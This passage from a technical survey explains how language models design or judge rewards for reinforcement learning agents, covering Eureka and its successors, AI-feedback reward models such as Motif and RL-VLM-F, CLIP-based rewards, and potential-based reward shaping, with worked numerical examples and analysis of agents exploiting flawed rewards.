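The average improvement was 52% on a normalised scale, where training directly on F scores 0 and training on the human reward scores 1. If those two methods scored 2 and 6 on a task and Eureka scored 8, its normalised score would be (8 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 1.5. Ma and colleagues limited each task's normalised score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, so that a few very large gains would not dominate the average.

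The comparison is unfair in both directions. The learning algorithm's settings were tuned for the human rewards, which puts Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka's result is the best of five complete runs, each with up to 80 candidates, while the human reward is a single function that nobody revised during the experiment.

Several variants show which parts of the loop matter:

- **No revision.** Sampling 32 first attempts gave worse results than two rounds of 16.
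- **No statistics on the terms.** When GPT-4 saw only F, the average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, and the drop was larger on tasks with more variables.
- **A weaker model.** With GPT-3.5 the results were worse, but they still matched or exceeded the human rewards on most of the Isaac Gym tasks.
- **A human starting point.** On the two-handed tasks tested, starting from the human-written reward beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka every time. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them.

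Eureka also helped train a simulated hand to spin a pen, which Ma and colleagues describe as a first. The policy learned through a curriculum, first rotating the pen to random orientations and then training on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. Without the first stage, it never completed a single turn.

### The score that decides

Eureka searches for the reward function R that maximises F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy that the learning algorithm produces from R, and F scores that policy. Eureka needs F before the search starts, and the benchmarks supplied it for all 29 tasks.

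| Task | What the description asks for | What F measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | keep the pole upright | how long the attempt lasts |
| Humanoid | run as fast as possible | distance gained per step |
| Cabinet | open the door | whether it has opened by more than 0.39 |
| Kettle | pour water from a kettle into a bucket | whether the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket |

GPT-4 therefore only has to produce a good candidate occasionally. If one candidate in twenty were good, a batch of 16 would contain at least one 56% of the time, and F would identify it. A random pick from the batch without F would still have only a 5% chance of being good. The success of such a search is therefore weak evidence that the model's first guess is reliable.

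This fits Wang and colleagues' result on the 8 × 8 key room, where agents trained on a reward function written in one attempt mostly either solved the task or failed. If the reward functions caused the difference, a search could keep the good ones, because it is easy to check whether an agent reached the goal. Eureka is best suited to this kind of task, where success is easy to recognise but too rare for an agent to learn from directly.

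However, the search can be no better than F. For example, a policy that holds the kettle over the bucket without pouring gets the maximum score by the measure in the table above. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) presents a later method that records which state variables earlier rewards used and how successful those rewards were, but it still relies on success criteria from experts.

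### What the search costs

Eureka generates 400 reward functions per task, in five runs of five rounds with 16 candidates each, and trains a policy with every function that executes. One run took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, so all five could take up to five days. Ma and colleagues report that agents learn faster from Eureka's rewards than from human-written ones, but their learning curves leave out the training done during the search.

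The method is practical because Isaac Gym simulates many robots in parallel, which can speed up training as much as a thousandfold. Xie and colleagues used simulators without this speedup, and training each policy took between half an hour and ten hours. At that rate, 400 candidates would take 200 to 4,000 hours.

Searching this way on a physical robot would be even slower, so researchers usually search in simulation and transfer the policy to the robot. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) cites DrEureka, a 2024 follow-up to Eureka that addresses this transfer and prompts the language model to consider safety.

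Other researchers have tried to reduce the amount of training. In *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024) develop the policy and the reward function together instead of training a new policy from scratch for every candidate reward function. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* uses the consistency of the language model's answers to identify redundant candidates and skips their simulations.

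### Separating the terms from their weights

Language models are better at naming the terms a reward function needs than at setting their weights. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) presents an early remedy that keeps the reward's structure and corrects its numerical values during training, using feedback from the robot's attempts and discrepancies in how those attempts rank. Applying this method to rewards generated by Text2Reward improved training.

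*R\** (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) also handles a reward function's structure and parameters separately. To find the structure, it keeps a population of modular reward functions, uses the language model to modify them, and exchanges modules between them. To set the parameters, it has the model write several "critic" programs that compare pieces of the agent's behaviour and vote on which is better. It then keeps only the confident verdicts and adjusts the parameters to agree with them. Li and colleagues report that, on robotic control tasks, R\* searched more efficiently and found better rewards than earlier methods, and that its rewards surpassed human-designed ones.

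Another weakness of Eureka is that GPT-4 rewrites the whole function in every round, so a useful term can disappear. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a permanent pool of terms, each with a name and a stated purpose. In each round, the language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite individual terms. If every new version of the pool scores well below the best result so far, the method goes back to the previous pool. Each term's weight combines the language model's assessment of the term with a measurement of how closely the term's value followed the agent's performance during training.

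Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with Eureka and *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses tree search to explore possible reward functions. All three methods used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and about 80 training runs per task.

| | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average normalised score, 7 Isaac Gym tasks | 2.14 | 2.63 | 3.29 |
| Average score, 10 two-handed tasks | 0.664 | 0.651 | 0.708 |
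| Tasks on which the method had the best mean | 8 | 3 | 6 |

MLREF's averages are 25.2% and 6.6% above the better of the other two methods, but Eureka, the oldest of the three, came first on more individual tasks. MLREF's lead depends on large gains on a few tasks, such as opening the cabinet (0.997, against 0.701 for RF-Agent and 0.397 for Eureka) and lifting a pot with two hands (0.930, against 0.569 for Eureka, which came second). It did much worse than Eureka at turning an object with one of the robot hands. The results are therefore fairly weak evidence that MLREF is better in general, although its scores fluctuated less from round to round.

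In MLREF, the choice of language model mattered more than any single part of the search. On three tasks, replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-4o reduced the average score to 40.9% of its normal level, while removing the pool reduced it to 73.2%. On the bottle-opening task, the swap to GPT-4o lowered the score from 0.987 to 0.041. Results from 2023 and 2024 may therefore understate what the same methods can do with newer models.

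*R²E* (October 2026) gives the model three roles (explorer, guardian and evolver) to balance trying new ideas against preserving what works. It leaves open how to learn from failed rewards as well as successful ones, and when to stop the search.

### Letting people replace the score

If nobody can write down F, people can judge the results instead. Ma and colleagues tried this with the running humanoid. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round and received a person's comments in everyday language instead of the statistics. The final policy ran slightly slower than the one selected using F, but its gait was steadier, and a large majority of 20 students preferred it. Even an obvious score, such as running speed, can leave out something people care about.

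*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) uses people's judgments to select candidate reward functions for tasks that are hard to quantify. It ranks the candidates by Elo ratings, which chess uses to turn wins and losses into a scale (Hazra and Sygkounas, 2025, slides). This removes the need for a formula to score the candidates, but people have to watch the behaviour that each one produces.

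### Letting the model write the score

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) introduces LEARN-Opt, a method in which the language model also supplies the score used to compare reward functions. The model receives only a description of the system and the goal, without source code. It proposes a way to measure success, then writes one program that computes this measure from the agent's recorded movements and another that ranks the candidate reward functions. It does this three times, and LEARN-Opt then selects the best reward function by majority vote among the three resulting evaluators.

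Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five tasks, using GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model. Each run had five rounds of eight candidate reward functions. They then trained new agents on each final reward, using four random seeds that the search had not used, and compared them with agents trained on the simulator's default reward. The table shows the three tasks on which higher numbers are better.

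| | Ant (speed) | Humanoid (speed) | Cabinet (share of steps open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reward | 7.04 | 5.79 | 0.36 |
| Eureka, average run | 5.55 | 3.99 | 0.07 |
| Eureka, best run | 7.82 | 5.90 | 0.26 |
| LEARN-Opt, average run | 5.30 | 4.46 | 0.15 |
| LEARN-Opt, best run | 8.07 | 5.42 | 0.52 |
| LEARN-Opt with a human-made score, average run | 7.01 | 4.53 | 0.16 |

Each method's average run was worse than the default reward on all five tasks. The best of ten runs was often better, and Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users should run the search several times. Ma and colleagues' headline results are also the best of several runs.

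This advice is hard to follow with LEARN-Opt, which is supposed to work without human-made measures. Cardenoso and Caarls used them, for example the ant's speed, to identify the best run. Someone without such measures would not know which of the ten rewards to use, and could expect a result closer to the average.

The last row shows roughly how much a human-made score helps. Selecting candidates with one raised the ant's average speed from 5.30 to 7.01, almost the level of the default reward, but made little difference on the other two tasks. Eureka did badly on the cabinet even with such a score. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute this to the source code in its prompt, which did not contain enough information about the goal.

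### Judging the behaviour from video

Lee and colleagues object to selecting reward functions by success rate, even when a success rate is available. In one of their tasks, a simulated humanoid has to walk to a package, stand behind it, and push it to a target while keeping contact. The humanoid trained with Eureka's reward threw the package to the target instead. Its success rate was high, and the statistics on the reward terms did not reveal the problem.

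The Reward Design Agent uses GPT-5 to divide the instruction into subtasks and write a reward term for each. After training, GPT-5 reviews videos of each policy, scores every subtask from 0 to 1, and explains what went wrong. The candidate with the highest average score goes on to the next round, so the selection doesn't use the benchmark's own success signal.

In the package task, an early policy leaned its torso against the box. In response to the weak hand contact, GPT-5 multiplied the reward for moving the box forward by the contact of whichever hand was touching the box less. The robot could then earn this reward only by pushing with both hands. Its success rate had reached 100% by the second round, while its agreement with the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the whole search, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

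The tests covered 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and four longer tasks for a humanoid. A different model, GPT-4.1, rated how well the final policies followed the instructions.

| | Tabletop: follows instruction | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: follows instruction | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
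| Human-written reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

(The figures for human-written rewards on the humanoid tasks come from the paper's chart; its text gives 0.25 and 0.08.)

On the tabletop tasks, the two automated methods perform similarly. On the humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent follows instructions better but succeeds less often, as expected if some of Eureka's successes came from shortcuts such as throwing. Video analysis accounted for most of the difference between the methods. On two difficult tasks, adding it to a version of Eureka raised the rating for following instructions from 0.35 to 0.82 and the success rate from 0.55 to 0.83.

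These results are more encouraging than LEARN-Opt's for tasks without a score, since selection by video alone led to 90% success on the tabletop tasks. The ratings for following instructions are less certain because one OpenAI model guided the search and another graded the outcome. The two models may make the same errors, and the experiment included no human ratings for comparison.

The method also requires many training runs, because each candidate needs its own. With one candidate per round instead of eight, success on the same two tasks fell from 100% to 20%. Dividing a task into subtasks can create conflicting rewards. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it.

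## Reward models trained on a language model's judgements

Reward code can only use information that the program stores as variables. Some agents receive only camera images or lines of text, and some goals are awkward to compute even with full access to a simulator. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of folding a cloth, where the code has to track many points on the fabric. The alternative is to judge what the agent observes. A language model can score each observation, or a program can measure how closely the observation matches a description of the goal. A language model can also compare pairs of observations, and a smaller model can learn a reward from those comparisons.

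### Direct scores

Kwon and colleagues used the simplest form of direct scoring, in which GPT-3 answered yes or no about each outcome. This method needs little data from the user. In the Ultimatum Game, they found that one example with a short explanation was enough for accurate labels, and that accuracy fell by about 32 points without the explanation. In the negotiation task, a conventional model needed hundreds more labelled examples to match what GPT-3 did with three.

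Scoring every observation with a language model is slow in long tasks. Some agents in this section trained for two billion steps, and scoring each step at a hundredth of a second per judgement would take more than seven months.

Scores can also carry too little information. Wang and colleagues asked a model that reads images to rate pictures of a robot opening a drawer on a scale from 0 to 1. A reward model trained on these ratings gave 0 at every step, even during a successful attempt, probably because most of the ratings were 0.

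### Similarity between embeddings

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, arranged so that similar contents have similar numbers. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned from captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. If **g** is the embedding of the goal text and **o** that of the agent's current view, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

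reward = (**g** · **o**) / (|**g**| |**o**|)

The reward is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It takes milliseconds to compute because no model has to generate an answer.

The drawback is that this reward lacks detail. *Preference VLM* (2025) plots it over an expert's successful attempt at a task. The curve reflects some of the progress but doesn't rise steadily towards the end, and the paper calls such rewards too coarse for handling objects.

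Simple text embeddings can also miss the meaning of a goal. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) trained two NetHack agents using an embedding that ignores word order. One agent's goal was to collect gold but not kill monsters, and the other's was to kill monsters but not collect gold. The two agents behaved almost identically, as one would expect when both goals use nearly the same words. Agents trained on a language model's labels did pursue different goals.

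### AI feedback and the Bradley-Terry model

In *AI feedback*, a language model sees two observations and chooses the one that shows more progress, or neither. A *reward model*, usually a small neural network, then learns to give each observation a number r that accounts for these choices. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

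P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

Training minimises the average of the following loss over all pairs:

- if the language model chose a: −log P(a preferred to b)
- if it chose b: −log P(b preferred to a)
- if it chose neither: half the sum of the two

Suppose the reward model gives 1 to the message "The door opens" and 0 to "It's solid stone". The formula then gives a probability of e/(e + 1), or 0.73, that the door message is preferred. If the language model chose the door message, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If it chose the stone message, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and training moves the two rewards closer together. If it judged the two messages equal, the loss is 0.81.

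If the language model chooses the door over the stone in three of every four comparisons, the loss is lowest when the door's reward is ln 3 (about 1.1) higher than the stone's. If it also chooses the stone over a third message three times out of four, the door's reward is 2.2 higher than the third message's. The formula predicts that the door would win 90% of comparisons with the third message, even if the language model never compared the two.

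The preferences determine only the differences between rewards. Adding 1 to every reward changes none of the preference probabilities, but it rewards an agent for making its episodes longer. The size of a difference can also be misleading. If the language model always prefers one option to another, widening the gap between their rewards always lowers the loss, so the final gap depends more on the network and the length of training than on how much better the preferred option is.

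### Motif: learning NetHack from its messages

The best-known use of AI feedback for game-playing agents comes from Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*. NetHack suits the method because it supplies its own captions. On 10% to 20% of screens, the game displays a short message, such as "You find a hidden door." Motif works as follows:

1. A standard agent trains on the game's score for a billion steps. The researchers save 100 of its episodes every 100 million steps, do this in ten separate runs, and draw 500,000 pairs of observations from the result.
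2. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, reads the messages in each pair. The prompt asks it to recall what it knows about NetHack, analyse both messages and then choose one or neither.
3. A small network learns a reward for messages from these choices.
4. A new agent learns to play using this reward, either alone or together with the game's own.

Before the last step, the researchers shift the rewards so that their average is zero, discard those below the median as too unreliable, and correct for repetition:

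reward = r(message) / N³

N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. A message earns its full reward the first time, an eighth of it the second time and a twenty-seventh the third time, so even endless repetition earns a total of only about 1.2 times the first reward. Without this correction, the agent got stuck in loops. Llama 2 favoured picking up and using armour and weapons, which is sensible in NetHack, but this version of the game gave the agent no actions for doing so.

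An agent trained only on Motif's reward ended with a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. Training on both rewards raised the score further. Klissarov and colleagues attribute the Motif agent's advantage to how it plays. The agent trained on the score hurries down into the dungeon, where it meets monsters it is too weak to fight, while Motif's agent kills more monsters, gains more experience and lives longer. Motif's agent also killed its own pet in 33% of games, though the rate varied widely between runs. The agent trained on the score, which gains points for killing the pet, did so in 99% of games.

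The remaining tasks had sparse rewards. Two of them required reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on the game's reward never succeeded at either, with or without a standard curiosity bonus, while Motif's agents made significant progress even without the game's reward. On an easier task, reaching the second level, Motif's agents learned faster than agents with the curiosity bonus but ended with a lower success rate. The hardest task was to find a character called the Oracle. Agents trained on both Motif's reward and the game's reward succeeded about 30% of the time, though largely by exploiting a loophole in how the game detects success.

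Several results suggest that the language model's knowledge matters here. A version that gave every message the same reward was not competitive. Preferences from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 led to more success in reaching the third level than those from its 13- and 7-billion-parameter versions. Changing one instruction in the prompt also changed how the agent played:

| Instruction | Effect compared with no instruction |
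|---|---|
| prefer gold | 106% more gold |
| prefer going down | 17% more descents |
| prefer combat | 150% more kills |

### Labelling the agent's own experience

Motif depends on a dataset collected by an agent trained on the game's score. On a task with no useful score, such an agent might never reach anything worth comparing. Klissarov and colleagues tested this dependence by removing every pair that included an observation from an episode scoring above a set limit. Performance fell only slightly with a limit of 700 points, which left about 100,000 pairs, but collapsed with a limit of 400, which left a few tens of thousands. Lowering the limit reduced both the quality of play and the amount of data, so the test doesn't show which was responsible.

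Zheng and colleagues removed the dataset altogether. In their system, ONI, the agent keeps playing while a separate machine runs Llama 3.1 8B, which labels the agent's messages as they arrive. The language model can keep up with at most about 0.04% of observations. They tried three ways of turning its answers into rewards:

- **Lookup.** The model labels a message helpful or unhelpful, and the program stores the label. The agent receives 1 whenever a message stored as helpful appears, and 0 otherwise.
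- **Classification.** A network learns to predict these labels, so it can also reward messages that the model has not labelled.
- **Ranking.** The model compares pairs, as in Motif.

Classification matched Motif on every task except the Oracle, where it still did well. Lookup was only slightly worse, because many useful messages recur early in the game. With only 1% of the labels, lookup got much worse but classification did not.

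Ranking observations by comparison had no clear advantage over classifying each one as helpful or not, at least in NetHack's early levels. Zheng and colleagues expect ranking to help more where observations are more varied, since a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a few gold pieces from a rare treasure.

They also tested the simple embedding described above, with a correction for repeated messages. It came close to Motif on the standard tasks but failed completely without the correction, so how a reward is processed can matter as much as its source.

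Counting repeats is difficult when observations rarely recur exactly. Klissarov and colleagues later replaced the count in NetHack with a different prompt, which showed the model two sequences of observations and steered it away from preferring repetitive ones. The results were similar, as long as the preferences came from the agent's current experience.

### Comparing images

RL-VLM-F needs no captions because its judge is a *vision-language model*, which takes both images and text as input. While the agent trains, the program draws random pairs of images from its experience and asks the model which one better achieves the goal. The model first describes and compares the two images, then chooses between them in a second step. The program discards pairs without a clear winner, trains the reward model on the rest, and uses it to recalculate the rewards for the agent's past experience.

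Wang and colleagues tested RL-VLM-F on seven simulated tasks: balancing a pole, three MetaWorld tasks with a robot arm, and three tasks with soft materials or liquid (folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water). They used Google's Gemini Pro as the judge, except in cloth folding, where it did poorly and they used GPT-4V instead. RL-VLM-F did better than direct scores and embedding rewards on all seven tasks. Agents trained with CLIP-based rewards solved only the pole task.

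The researchers also trained agents on preferences calculated from each task's official reward, which should have set an upper limit on performance. RL-VLM-F did as well as these agents on every task except cloth folding, and did better at sweeping a cube into a hole. The researchers suspect the official reward for sweeping was flawed, since it also gives credit for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

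The verdicts were right more often than wrong in every task, and accuracy generally rose with the difference in progress between the two images. The method is therefore better at telling a closed drawer from an open one than at guiding the last centimetre of a movement. The learned rewards were noisy, with many small dips during a successful attempt, but good enough to train on.

In the MetaWorld tasks, the simulator hid the robot arm to help the model focus on the object. A single image cannot show speed or direction. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) instead compares short stretches of behaviour, using the first, middle and last frame of each, and trains the policy directly on the preferences.

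### Four sources of reward compared

Klissarov and colleagues compared direct scores, embeddings, AI feedback and reward code in the environments from their prediction tests: the five harder MiniWob tasks, Wordle, NetHack and three MetaWorld tasks. Llama 3 judged text and PaliGemma judged images. The agents received no reward from the environment, and each result is an average over ten random seeds.

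| Source of reward | What the model or program supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | a choice between two observations | worked in all four environments |
| Direct score | a number from 0 to 5 | almost equal to AI feedback in MiniWob, much worse in NetHack |
| Code | a program that computes the reward | depended on whether symbolic features were available |
| Embeddings | similarity to the goal text | worst overall |

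The comparison with direct scores changes both the type of judgement and whether a reward model is trained on it. The agent receives direct scores unaltered, whereas a reward model trained on many preferences can average out inconsistent answers. Wang and colleagues' experiment is fairer in this respect, because they trained a reward model on scores as well as on preferences. Preferences still worked better on all seven tasks. However, Zheng and colleagues' yes-or-no labels did as well as rankings, so the advantage of comparisons isn't universal. It may be largest where progress is a matter of degree, as in folding a cloth, and smallest for messages about clearly good events.

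Klissarov and colleagues also compared AI feedback with rewards designed by people. AI feedback averaged 89.93 across the environments, and the human-designed rewards averaged 86.3. These averages combine success rates with NetHack scores, which the researchers expressed as a share of the highest score recorded.

The MetaWorld part of the average for AI feedback comes from PaliGemma after it was fine-tuned on captions, so the average doesn't show what the original models could do. Without this fine-tuning, PaliGemma mostly failed on the sweeping task. Klissarov and colleagues present the average as a sign of comparable performance, since an expert could always write the same knowledge into a reward.

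### Why a poor player can be a useful judge

Llama 3 and PaliGemma produced useful rewards where GPT-4o played badly, even though GPT-4o was given example solutions and asked to criticise its own choices. This may be because a judge only has to recognise a better situation, not choose the actions that lead to it. In Motif, for example, Llama 2 judges situations without seeing the actions.

Mistakes also do less harm when a language model judges than when it plays. A player that chooses correctly 95% of the time gets through 100 steps without an error in only 0.6% of attempts, and in a game like NetHack one error can be fatal. If a judge prefers the better of two messages in only 70% of comparisons and errs at random, the Bradley-Terry model still gives the better message the higher reward, by about 0.85.

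This protection doesn't cover mistakes that the judge makes consistently. For example, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues noticed that Llama 2 tended to prefer longer messages. More comparisons wouldn't remove such a bias, because the reward model would learn it too.

### Preferences and value functions

A good judge can also make credit assignment easier. The language model prefers "The door opens" because something useful may lie behind the door, even though opening it has no value in itself. Klissarov and colleagues plotted a reward model's output over an episode of a key-and-door task and found that it rewarded picking up the key and opening the door. An agent trained on this reward reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps that an agent trained on the sparse reward needed.

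In this respect, the reward resembles a value function. The researchers measured this by correlating the AI-feedback reward with agents' value functions at different stages of training. The correlation was higher for later, better policies than for early ones, and higher than the correlation between the environment's own reward and the same value functions. In Wordle, they wrote a near-optimal player as a program, estimated its value function from the outcomes of its games, and found that it correlated almost perfectly with the AI-feedback reward.

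The Wordle result is the strongest of these because the comparison is with a player known to be good. It shows that the model's preferences can identify promising situations in a familiar game. Klissarov and colleagues found a much weaker correlation when they changed the meaning of the colours.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the reward will produce good behaviour, because it is an average over the sampled situations, and training may lead the agent to the few where the reward is wrong. A value function can also be a poor reward even when it is exactly right. Suppose standing in the open doorway of the key room has a value of 0.9, and an agent receives that value as its reward at every step. With γ = 0.99, waiting there for 100 steps gives a discounted return of about 57, whereas walking to the goal ends the episode with a reward of 1. Motif's correction for repetition reduces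 this problem by shrinking the reward each time a message repeats.

### Reward-Zero and the return of embeddings

The low cost of embeddings has kept researchers interested in them. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, score a camera image with CLIP as follows:

score = 0.7 × similarity to the goal text − 0.3 × similarity to the first image of the episode

The second term is meant to encourage the agent to leave its starting situation. The researchers first checked the score without training an agent. They took frames from six successful episodes of five simulated robot tasks, at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion, and counted how often the score rose from one frame to the next. For comparison, they had a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, describe each frame, and used text embeddings to compare the description with the goal.

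| Method | Forward steps detected (of 18) | Jumps from 0% to 100% detected (of 6) | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with the penalty | 13 | 6 | 5 milliseconds |
| Caption, model told the goal | 12 | 5 | 2 seconds |
| Caption, model not told the goal | 12 | 6 | 2 seconds |
| Caption, completed actions only | 0 | 0 | 2 seconds |

The speed advantage is large, but the difference in accuracy is only one step. Random guessing would get at least 13 of 18 right about 5% of the time. The perfect result on jumps is also partly due to how the score is calculated. The score penalises similarity to the first image, so the penalty is largest at the start and any visible change reduces it. If a robot knocks the cabinet without opening the drawer, and the similarity falls from 1 to 0.95, the score still rises by 0.015.

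Qwen's captions sometimes described a peg as partly inserted when it was lying on the table. The prompt for the last row of the table allowed the answer "No actions completed", and the model gave that answer for every frame.

Zhang and colleagues then added their reward to the handmade one that a standard learning algorithm was already using. In the experiment they report in most detail, a four-legged robot that had to walk to a target learned faster and succeeded more often with both rewards than with the handmade one alone. This supports using Reward-Zero to supplement a handmade reward, but it doesn't show that it can replace one.

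The scores rose most reliably when the scene changed visibly, such as when a drawer opened. They were less reliable for small objects. In the insertion task, the peg was about 7 pixels long in CLIP's input image, small enough to fit inside one of the square patches that CLIP divides an image into.

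## Reward shaping that leaves the goal unchanged

Adding a language model's score to a task's own reward can speed up learning, but it can also change which behaviour earns the most reward. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for riding towards the goal but not penalising it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) use this case to introduce *potential-based shaping*, a way of adding rewards so that the agent gains nothing from such loops.

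### A loop in the key room

Suppose the agent is facing the key, and after picking it up needs 20 more actions to reach the goal. With γ = 0.95, the goal's reward of 1 is worth 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. An experimenter now adds a bonus of 0.1 for each pickup. The agent can pick up the key, drop it and pick it up again for ever, which is worth

0.1 × (1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 1.03

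Going to the goal gives a return of only 0.46, even with the bonus for the first pickup. An agent that maximises its return will therefore never open the door.

Giving the bonus only once per episode stops the agent from looping to collect it again. Wang and colleagues point out that even a one-time bonus can change which behaviour the agent prefers, and that the rewards their language model generated are not guaranteed to avoid this.

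### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that is always safe in this respect. It starts from a function Φ, called the *potential*, that gives every state a score. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the task's reward,

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Whatever the scores are, the optimal policies stay the same. To see why, add up the extra rewards over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, discounting each as usual:

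[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the last term is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This doesn't depend on what the agent does, so every policy's return from s₀ changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The same holds from any other state:

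- V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)
- Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The advantage of an action therefore doesn't change. Klassen adds that shaping also preserves near-optimal policies, so a policy that falls 0.01 short of the best return with shaping also falls 0.01 short without it.

In the key room, let the potential be 1 while the agent holds the key, and 0 otherwise and at the goal.

| Move | Extra reward |
|---|---|
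| Pick up the key | 0.95 × 1 − 0 = +0.95 |
| Take a step while holding the key | 0.95 × 1 − 1 = −0.05 |
| Drop the key | 0.95 × 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Reach the goal with the key | 0.95 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

An agent that drops the key and picks it up again now receives −1 + 0.95 × 0.95, a loss of about 0.10. It would lose the same amount by standing still with the key for two steps, so it gains nothing from the loop. On the way from the key to the goal, the discounted extra rewards add up to zero, and the goal is still worth 0.36. Only the timing of the rewards changes. The agent receives a large reward as soon as it picks up the key, and later negative rewards cancel it out.

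Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may lead to a suboptimal policy.

### Conditions for the guarantee

The term γᵀΦ(s_T) has to vanish. In a task that never ends, it vanishes if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If episodes end, every terminal state needs a potential of zero, as Müller and Kudenko (2026) note in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*.

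Suppose the key room also contains lava, which ends the episode without a reward, and the program leaves the potential at 1 if the agent is holding the key at the end. An agent that picks up the key and steps into the lava on its fifth action gets a return of 0.95⁵, or 0.77. Walking to the goal takes 21 actions and gives a return of 0.95²⁰ + 0.95²¹, or 0.70, so the shaping has made the lava the better choice.

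The cancellation also requires F to use the same discount factor as the agent's return. The simple proof assumes a fixed potential, but Devlin and Kudenko extended the result in 2012 to potentials that change during training. F must then use the same score for a state when the agent leaves it as when the agent entered it, even if the potential has changed in between. This matters for language models, because a learned potential usually improves as the agent gathers data.

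Potential-based rewards cannot replace the task's reward. On their own, they give every policy the same return from a given state, so the agent would have nothing to optimise.

### A potential as a first guess

The best potential would be the optimal value function V\*. The shaped reward for an action would be r + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s), which on average equals the action's advantage under the optimal policy. This average would be 0 for the best action and negative for every other action. The agent could pick the right action by looking one step ahead, with no credit assignment left to do. The closer a potential is to V\*, the more useful it is. In one of Ng and colleagues' grid experiments, each step gave a reward of −1 and a move succeeded 80% of the time. As the potential, they used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is a rough estimate of V\*.

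Some learning algorithms keep a table of Q-values and correct it after each step. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that starts with the potential in its table makes the same corrections throughout training as an agent that starts without it and receives the shaping rewards. The potential therefore acts as a first guess that experience can overwrite, which makes it more like a prior than Choi and colleagues' bonus is.

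That can take a long time. Suppose the potential of a useless corner is 10. With a learning rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.95, each action that keeps the agent in the corner lowers that action's estimated value by only half a percent. The agent would have to try such an action about 660 times before the estimate fell below the goal's value of 0.36. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only which policies are optimal in the end, and that a bad potential can slow learning without limit.

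The size of the potential also matters. If a state next to the goal has a potential of 5, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 − 5 = −4. The best policy is unchanged, but an agent whose estimates start at zero will at first learn to avoid the goal. Müller and Kudenko (2025) trace such effects to the agent's initial Q-values and the size of the task's own reward in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

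*Q-shaping* uses a language model's approximate Q-values to shape the agent's Q-values directly. *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping* (Wu, 2024) tested the method in 20 environments. It reports that sample efficiency (how much an agent learns from a given amount of experience) was 16.87% higher than with the best alternative in each environment, and 253.80% higher than with reward shaping by language models. Wu also states that the method keeps the optimal policy because training can correct wrong values.

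### Shortening the planning horizon

An agent with a perfect potential would need to look only one step ahead, but a standard algorithm has no way of knowing this. It keeps the same discount factor and still tries to work out the distant consequences of each action. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, therefore change the discount factor too. They call their guess of the value function a *heuristic*, h, and train the agent with

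- reward: r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)
- discount factor: λγ

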